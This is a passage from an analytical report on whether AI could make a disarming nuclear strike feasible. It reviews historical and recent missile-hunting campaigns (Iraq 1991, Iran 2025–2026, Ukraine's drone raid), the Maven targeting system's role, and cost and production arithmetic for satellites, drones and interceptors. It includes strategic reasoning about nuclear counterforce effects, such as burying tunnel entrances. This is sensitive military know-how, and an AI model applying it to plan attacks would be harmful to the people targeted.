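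The defenders killed so many of the attackers on 20 May that the Germans held no airfield by nightfall. But the officer defending the airfield at Maleme had lost contact with his forward companies, believed the enemy had overrun them, and withdrew during the night from the hill above the runway. German transport aircraft began landing reinforcements the next day, and by the start of June the Allies had lost the island. Keegan concludes that knowing the enemy's plan does not protect a commander who lacks the means to defeat it. Freyberg was short of radios, artillery and transport, and the last British fighters had left the day before the attack.

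Other historians put more blame on Freyberg's judgement. They think he misread one of the deciphered messages, expected a large landing from the sea, and kept troops on the coast when he needed them at Maleme. If so, a better reader of the same message might have held the island. Crete supports both sides of the argument about AI. An AI adviser could have corrected Freyberg's reading, but without working radios it could not have told the officer at Maleme that his companies were still fighting.

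### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

The 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles is closer to finding nuclear launchers. Iraq fired about 40 Scuds at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia in under six weeks, from trucks that crews hid before and after each launch. The coalition controlled the air within days and had every kind of sensor then in service.

*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) describes how the Iraqis prepared their Scud force for the war. On the first night, coalition aircraft bombed the fixed launch sites, which turned out to be decoys. The mobile launchers had already scattered. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. They hid launchers in gullies, in culverts and under highway bridges, and disguised some supply trucks as civilian buses. At the start of the war, American analysts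 estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, a figure the Pentagon later thought too low.

Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. They made roughly 1,500 actual strikes on missile-related targets, according to an extract from the official Gulf War Air Power Survey in Frontline's *weapons* pages. American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, while Iraq said it had lost none, Time reported afterwards. UN inspectors in Iraq after the war found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

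| Who counted | Mobile launchers destroyed |
|---|---|
| Coalition aircrews | About 80 |
| Coalition special forces | About 20 |
| American commanders, during the war | 16 |
| Gulf War Air Power Survey | None that it could confirm for fixed-wing aircraft |
| UN inspectors | No hard evidence of any destroyed from the air |
| Iraq | None |

Aircrews and special forces together reported destroying nearly three times as many launchers as analysts thought Iraq had, so comparing the two figures during the war would have exposed the problem. The crews reported honestly, but they had usually destroyed one of the decoys or tanker trucks mentioned earlier. People who judge a campaign by such reports mistake claimed kills for confirmed ones, which is easy to do because confirmation is the last step of the kill chain and often the hardest. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic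 Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) notes that Iraq could move or hide a damaged launcher before anyone photographed it.

Delay partly explains the failure. When British special forces found a launcher, Rosenau writes, 50 minutes or more passed before an aircraft dropped a bomb. The Pentagon estimated that a launcher could drive 5 miles in ten minutes. At that speed, an aircraft would have to search up to 78 square miles after ten minutes and almost 2,000 after 50. Faster communications and analysis would have helped, and AI could now provide both.

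However, the survey also describes cases with no delay. Strike aircraft crews saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions, but located the launcher well enough to attack it on only eight. They saw about half of all launches, so fewer than one launch in ten led to an attack by an aircraft that had seen it. More than 80% of launches took place at night, and the aircraft's infrared sensors and radar could not tell a launcher from a lorry at that distance. The survey concluded that crews were extremely unlikely to find a launcher even when they knew roughly where to look. In the other 34 cases, crews could not attack because they could not identify the launcher, though a modern recognition program might have done better.

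The hunt may still have reduced the number of launches. Iraq averaged 14.7 launches a week, fewer than in its 1988 missile attacks on Iranian cities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency found that launches from western Iraq fell to about four a week after the second week. The agency thought the hunt had probably contributed to the lower numbers but did not consider the figures conclusive, because Iraq had different aims in the two wars. The agency's analysts hoped to apply the lessons to Soviet mobile intercontinental missiles. They expected better secret information to narrow the search areas, but doubted that it could ever make a mobile launcher as easy to attack as a fixed target.

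Bombers had done no better against German rockets in the Second World War. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, cites Mark Kipphut's history of such hunts for the point that ground troops finally stopped Germany's V-weapon attacks by overrunning the launch sites.

### Israel and the United States against Iran's launchers

Aircraft have done much better since. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's missile force for 12 days. Israeli agents used drones they had smuggled into Iran to attack air defences and launchers. Israeli jets and drones could soon circle over western Iran and look for launchers. The Israeli military said it had destroyed more than 200 launchers, about half of Iran's total. Nobody outside the two governments could check that figure, and Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel.

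A much larger campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The White House said that American forces alone had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that about 1,500 of these belonged to Iran's air defences. Destroying them let aircraft and drones return to the same launch areas day after day, which attackers could not expect to do over Russia or China.

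Officials have described the results very differently. Ten days into the war, President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". At the end of March, American intelligence agencies could confirm the destruction of only about a third of the missiles, according to a Reuters report relayed in 444's *Az USA szerint Irán rakétáinak csak harmadát sikerült biztosan megsemmisíteni* (2026). They thought that bombs had probably destroyed or buried another third. A week later, Kogan's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) cited a CNN report that about half the launchers had survived, including some that were buried. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes newer classified assessments that the New York Times obtained in May.

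| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Reuters, via 444 | 70% destroyed | A third confirmed destroyed, a third uncertain |
| Early April | US intelligence, via CNN | About half intact, counting buried ones | No figure |
| 8 April | White House | No figure | Arsenal "razed" |
| Early May | US intelligence, via the New York Times | About 70% still in the field | About 70% of the pre-war stock left |
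| November | US intelligence, via the Wall Street Journal | No figure | 1,500 to 2,500, at least half the pre-war stock |

The March figure of 70% counts launchers reported killed, while the May figure of 70% counts launchers Iran still had. If Iran had 100 launchers before the war, the first figure leaves 30 and the second leaves 70. The difference depends partly on whether a launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance counts as killed, since it is out of action only until someone digs it out. By May, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites. But even if all 40 extra launchers had been buried in March, 40 of the 70 reported kills lasted less than two months.

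The number of Iranian missiles was uncertain from the beginning. Before the war, the Israeli military estimated that Iran had about 2,500 that could reach Israel. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in November that Iran had fired more than 2,200 since February, had at least 1,700 left, and was building about 50 a month. At that rate, Iran would have built about 425 in eight and a half months, so it must have started with nearly 3,500 even if the bombing destroyed none. Some of the missiles fired were probably short-range ones that the Israeli estimate left out. Otherwise, the attackers had badly underestimated the arsenal. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, warned in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such estimates can have "extremely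 low confidence" even with access to all classified information.

The campaign sharply reduced Iran's attacks, a considerable military success by the standards of 1991. A Pentagon official said in late March that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90% since the start of the war. But launches can fall because crews are hiding or saving missiles as well as because they have been killed, so the fall does not show that the attackers had destroyed 90% of the force.

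### What AI targeting added

The United States used an AI system, Maven Smart System, to help choose the targets in Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that the software, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Recognition programs mark possible targets on the map. An officer can then compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result without changing systems. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude during the campaign, answers questions about the data and suggests courses of action.

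Maven helps most clearly with clearing backlogs. In 2022 a satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. In American exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds, though humans still made the final decisions.

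But the pace soon dropped. After three weeks, the United States was striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The drop may mean that the easiest targets had gone, that aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, or that commanders were saving weapons. American forces were short of weapons. They had used about 1,100 stealthy long-range cruise missiles, nearly as many as they had left, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times as many as the Pentagon buys in a year. They also had too few bombs that could penetrate deep bunkers, and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea. So at many missile sites they collapsed the entrances and left the missiles and launchers inside, and Iran dug them out.

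At those sites the attackers knew where to strike but were limited by their supply of bombs, so finding more targets faster would not have helped. Better planning might have helped a little, for example by bombing the entrances that would take longest to clear.

Nobody has published how many launchers Maven found or how many of its suggestions were wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in Iran, so outsiders cannot separate its contribution from those of drones, precise weapons and control of the air, all of which have improved since 1991.

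An American strike on the first day shows the harm that old information can do. It hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, the school had once been part of a military base, and American maps had not been updated to show the change. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error, and officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely. A system that chose targets a hundred times faster from the same maps would make the same mistake sooner and leave people less time to catch it.

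### Drones against parked bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 comes closest to replacing military hardware with planning. Ukraine had no aircraft or missile that could reliably reach the Belaya air base in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres away, so its security service spent about 18 months preparing a drone attack instead. Agents smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which unsuspecting lorry drivers delivered near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones flew out. Remote pilots steered them using Russian mobile-phone networks.

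The drones cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each, and they destroyed very expensive bombers that Russia can no longer build. Good planning replaced a fleet of long-range aircraft in this case by bringing the drones within a few kilometres of their targets. An AI that could organise many such operations at once would threaten any force at a known location.

The aircraft were parked in the open, however, where commercial satellites had photographed them for years, so the planners didn't have to find moving targets. The operation also needed agents, lorries, a workshop inside Russia and a good deal of luck. The attack on a fifth base failed because the drones burned in their lorry.

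The claims again exceeded the evidence. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, about a third of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. American officials thought about 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed, and analysts who counted wrecks in satellite pictures also found close to 10 destroyed. The attack left Russia's silos, submarines and mobile launchers untouched.

### How far these cases apply to nuclear forces

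The hunts for Iraqi and Iranian missiles lasted for weeks, during which the other side kept firing. A constant rate of loss shows how far that is from a disarming strike. If an attacker destroys a share d of the remaining launchers each day, the share left after t days is

(1 − d)ᵗ.

The next table uses three possible results for a 38-day campaign, which cover the range of estimates for Iran's launchers. It assumes that the hider does not repair or replace any launchers.

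| Destroyed in 38 days | Average daily loss | Time to destroy 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 490 days |
| 50% | 1.8% | 250 days |
| 70% | 3.1% | 145 days |

Attackers in real campaigns usually destroy more at the beginning, when they have the advantage of surprise. But even if the attacker in the last row had achieved half of its kills in the first hour, it would have destroyed only 35 of 100 launchers, and the other 65 could have fired. That may be a good start in a conventional war, but a nuclear-armed state would need to fire only a few missiles. Iran fired more than 2,200 while the United States and Israel were hunting its force.

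A nuclear attacker would have some advantages over the pilots of 1991. A pilot had to see a launcher to bomb it, while a 100-kiloton warhead destroys launchers almost 3 kilometres from where it explodes. A warhead arriving within about four minutes of each Scud launch the pilots saw would probably have destroyed most of the launchers they lost track of, provided they had located the launch point closely enough. But the launcher would already have fired its missile. A nuclear attacker would also not have to leave tunnels merely blocked for lack of conventional bombs. A warhead exploding at the surface can crush a shallow tunnel, and can bury the entrance of a deep one far more thoroughly than conventional bombs can.

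Blocking entrances would be more useful in a disarming strike than the Iranian campaign suggests if the attacker only needs to prevent retaliation for a few hours while it sends a second wave. Advocates of damage limitation might accept the risk of relying on this. The attacker would have to keep watching every entrance, however, because a crew that dug its way out a week later could still destroy a city.

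Unconfirmed kills would also matter far more in a nuclear attack. Suppose an attacker receives reports that its first wave has destroyed 95 of 100 launchers, but those reports are as unreliable as the March figure for Iran, where four of every seven launchers counted as destroyed were back in the field by May. Then about 41 launchers are gone and 59 remain. Commanders attacking Iran had weeks to take new pictures and strike again. After a nuclear first wave, smoke and dust would hide many of the targets, and the attacker's leader would have only minutes to decide whether to believe the first report.

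None of these campaigns involved hunting missile submarines. The closest precedent is the Battle of the Atlantic, in which the Allies read many of the U-boats' messages but still took years to sink the boats.

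## Whether intelligence could supply the missing hardware

American forces ran short of deep-penetrating bombs in Iran because the bombs are expensive and slow to make. No AI could have produced more of them during the campaign, but an AI that had started work several years earlier might have made them cheap. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) applies this reasoning to most of the hardware a disarming strike needs. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also wrote the longer essay cited earlier under the name pimpale.

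He accepts that a lack of hardware has held attackers back, but he thinks this is because enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to disarm a rival have been too expensive, not because physics rules them out. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. It is doubtful whether radar or laser satellites could detect a slow, deep submarine at any price, but cost and production capacity would matter for any sensor that did work.

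### How much of the cost is mental work

If mental work accounts for a share m of the cost of a product, and AI makes that work free, the product becomes

1 ÷ (1 − m)

times cheaper. At a share of 60%, the cost falls 2.5 times. A tenfold fall requires a share of 90%.

Pimpale argues that the share in aerospace is high. He cites a 2021 index by Edward Felten of Princeton and others that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. That index doesn't measure how much of the cost AI could remove. More useful evidence comes from his analysis of the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28–48% of their spending, administration, sales and legal work took 21–22%, and building and launching the products took the remaining 31–51%. The table shows how much cheaper those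 products would become if AI made various parts of the work free.

| What becomes free | If production is 51% of cost | If production is 31% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| All research and administration | 2.0 times cheaper | 3.2 times cheaper |
| The same, and half of production | 3.9 times | 6.5 times |
| The same, and 80% of production | 9.8 times | 16 times |

Even these figures are too high, because research spending includes propellant, test facilities and hardware, as Pimpale notes. If those make up a fifth of that spending, both figures in the last row drop to about 6. A tenfold reduction would therefore require AI to eliminate nearly all the cost of production, and Pimpale's forecast doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

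His reply is that the parts a company buys would also become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and testing. This is a good point, and it changes the arithmetic. Suppose a satellite company spends 60% of its money on mental work, 30% on parts, and 10% on manual labour and raw materials. If its suppliers and their suppliers divide their spending in the same way, the total share of mental work, M, satisfies

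M = 0.6 + 0.3M,

so M is 86% and the satellite becomes 7 times cheaper instead of 2.5. This assumes that every supplier passes on its savings, which the only maker of an essential part might not do.

But the savings per satellite shrink as the fleet grows. Star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers must recover their research costs from few sales. If a new satellite costs $1 billion to develop and $1 million to build, a fleet of 100 costs $11 million per satellite, and free development would cut that to $1 million. A fleet of 10,000 costs $1.1 million per satellite, and free development would save only 9%. Rocket Lab and Firefly are small companies still developing new rockets, so estimates based on their accounts probably overstate how much AI would save on a very large fleet.

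Mass production can bring large savings without advanced AI. The Space Development Agency, an American military office that buys small satellites in large batches, pays about $14 million for each of its data-relay satellites, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. Outside estimates put a Starlink communications satellite at around $1 million. The military satellites carry encryption and other equipment that Starlink does not need, but the difference suggests that Pimpale's tenfold fall is possible for some hardware and that much of it would come from building in volume.

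Some costs would hardly change. In his longer essay, Pimpale estimates that AI and better management could cut the price of a ground-based missile interceptor from $70 million to $3 million. The silo that holds it costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which he does not expect AI to reduce much. So although the interceptor would be 23 times cheaper, the interceptor and silo together would be less than 4 times cheaper. He suggests keeping several interceptors at each site to share the cost.

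### What the fleets would cost

MacDonald estimated that tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites would cost a few hundred billion dollars; this report uses $300 billion. The price of the US Navy's Orca is a rough guide to the cost of underwater drones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American government programmes, reported in 2022 that the Navy's order for five Orcas was at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original estimate. That implies a total of about $620 million, or $124 million each. Stefanick's relay system needed about 100,000 drones, while the alternative design using buoys and satellite links needed roughly a hundred.

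| Fleet | At these prices | 2.5 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | $300 billion | $120 billion | $30 billion |
| 100,000 underwater drones | $12 trillion | $5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 100 underwater drones | $12 billion | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |

The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence. It could buy the satellites over ten years with less than 4% of that budget, so it does not need AI to make them affordable. But it could not afford 100,000 Orcas even at a tenth of the price. The alternative design, if it worked, would cut the cost by a factor of a thousand, far more than AI is likely to cut the price of each drone.

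### Whether cheaper hardware reverses the cost-exchange ratio

A rival can respond to a growing fleet of satellites or interceptors by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on additional weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building interceptors loses the arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, that side would win. This matters for a disarming strike because the attacker would use interceptors against any missiles that survived.

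However, a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold, and the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Russia's costs might also fall. In the longer essay, Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available AI that is several years behind the best. If that made Russian missiles 2.5 times cheaper while American interceptors became ten times cheaper, the ratio of interceptor price to missile price would fall only fourfold.

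As with search munitions stored in orbit, only the interceptors near a launch could reach the missile in time. In his longer essay, Pimpale calculates that it would take 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same place. He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, assuming each costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch. At those prices, each missile the rival adds to the salvo costs the attacker another $2 billion. An American missile submarine costs roughly $10 billion and carries 16 missiles, or about $600 million per missile including the submarine. So even after the fall in costs, the cost ratio would favour a rival that fired its missiles together. The attacker would do better against a few surviving launchers scattered across a large country, since each carries only one missile and the same interceptors protect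 against launches from anywhere.

### From a design to a fleet

Building a fleet can take years after the design exists, which people who expect AI to solve the hardware problem often overlook. When the US Navy ordered its Orcas in 2019, Boeing had already built and tested a large prototype, the Echo Voyager. By 2022 the programme was at least three years late, and the GAO criticised the navy for not making Boeing show that it was ready to build the drones. The delay has since grown to five years, according to O'Connor. Morgan Bazilian of the Colorado School of Mines told him that the United States and its allies lack "a robust industrial base for maritime drones".

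The Orca may be an unusually slow case. Anduril and the Australian navy developed another very large drone, the Ghost Shark, in about three years, and Australia ordered dozens in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose Anduril to build one for the US Navy. Good management can therefore save years, and an AI that managed projects well might save more.

Satellite makers have already increased production quickly. According to GeekWire, SpaceX built an average of about 70 Starlink satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026. Amazon went from one satellite a month to "tens" a week in just over a year. At SpaceX's rate, a factory could build MacDonald's minimum of 50 satellites in five days, although radar satellites need large antennas and much more power.

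The Space Development Agency has found it harder to expand. It planned to launch its first operational group of satellites over ten months, starting in September 2024. The first launch was a year late, and by October 2026 only 84 of the planned 154 were in orbit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation* describes shortages of laser communication terminals and encryption devices. The agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said moving from a few satellites to many had exposed choke points, and that "you don't realize the weak points until you actually do it".

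Suppose each satellite needs four laser terminals and the only supplier makes 12 a week. The satellite factory can complete only three satellites a week, even if AI has redesigned its assembly line to complete 20. For the factory to complete 20, the supplier must make 80 terminals a week, which may require new machines, trained technicians and more parts from its own suppliers. AI can predict the shortage and plan around it, but someone still has to expand the supplier's factory.

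AI might have prevented some of the agency's other delays. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the agency overestimated how ready its technology was, and that contractors underestimated how complex the work would be. Raytheon gave up a contract for seven satellites because they needed far more software than it had planned for. A software problem also held up Northrop Grumman's first satellites. An AI that programmed well might have solved both problems, but it could not have shortened the 45-day government shutdown that halted preparations for one launch. The agency also learned from experience. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the agency was checking the satellites launched in July much faster than the earlier ones.

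These satellites last about five years, so the agency must launch 100 a year indefinitely to keep 500 in orbit. A state that builds its fleet slowly may have to start replacing the first satellites before it has launched the last.

### Rockets, tests and shipyards

Pimpale's 100,000 orbital interceptors would weigh about a tonne each. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX says it has launched over 80% of all mass sent into orbit each year since 2023, or about 7,400 tonnes. If the 7,400 tonnes is SpaceX's total from 2023 to March 2026, the company launched about 2,300 tonnes a year. At that rate, putting 100,000 tonnes into orbit would take more than 40 years.

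Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing, would change this calculation. The company's goal is for it to carry 100 tonnes per flight, according to Tunguz, an investor who summarised its share prospectus. At that capacity, a thousand flights would be enough, taking less than three years at one a day. If the interceptors also lasted five years, replacing them would take another 200 flights a year. Pimpale's $20 billion figure depends on Starship too, because he assumes a launch price of $100 a kilogram instead of today's $1,600. But Advanced Television's *SpaceX* reports that by mid-2026 the company had not yet used Starship to launch its satellites.

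Starship also shows why research is only partly mental work. SpaceX spent $3 billion developing it in 2025, compared with the $4 billion its space business earned, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Much of that work is building rockets, flying them and finding out why they fail. Better simulations could reduce the number of test flights, but engineers would still need some to check the simulations. Pimpale agrees that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments.

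The average American weapon programme takes about 12 years to deliver, according to the GAO. If mental work took up 60% of that time and AI made it instant, almost five years would remain. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two and new submarines five to seven years, even with extremely advanced AI doing most of the design. American shipyards have recently delivered little more than one attack submarine a year. Doubling the fleet of 50 at that pace would take about 40 years, even if the navy retired none. The 2,600 searchers in the earlier sonar example would need about 340,000 sailors if each carried a crew of 130. That is roughly the size of the entire US Navy, so the searchers would have to be drones.

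Pimpale calls mass production the biggest uncertainty in detecting submarines. Running a factory well depends largely on knowledge that workers have never written down, so AI can't easily learn it from text. He also concedes that launch rates and production lines, rather than design, would determine how soon orbital interceptors were ready.

### Automated factories

Robots could remove much of this limit. If AI could control machines that weld, assemble and test as well as skilled workers do, manual labour would become cheap too, and the machines could build more machines, so output could grow exponentially. Raising SpaceX's launch capacity from 2,300 to 100,000 tonnes a year takes about 5.4 doublings, which would take about five and a half years if capacity doubled every year, or 16 months if it doubled every three months.

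People have achieved the slower of these rates without AI. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling every year. Amazon's satellite factory grew faster, but it was filling a new plant with machines that other companies had already learned to make. Such growth could continue only if chip makers, machine-tool makers and every other supplier grew at a similar rate.

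Raw materials would not be a serious obstacle. The world produces around 70 million tonnes of aluminium a year, 700 times the weight of Pimpale's interceptors. The beginning would probably be the slowest stage, because today's factories would have to build the first robots at today's speed. That stage is the main reason to doubt a date such as the mid-2030s, and nobody has good evidence yet on how long it would take.

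In this scenario AI produces hardware instead of replacing it. An attacker that succeeded this way would have far more satellites, drones and rockets than any state has today. Winter-Levy and Lalwani could therefore be right that finding submarines takes an enormous number of vehicles, and Aschenbrenner could be right that a lead in AI would eventually provide them. Until then, if an attacker had a perfect design for the seabed sensors in the earlier example but had laid only 500 of the 32,000, it could watch about 1.6% of the ocean it needed to cover.
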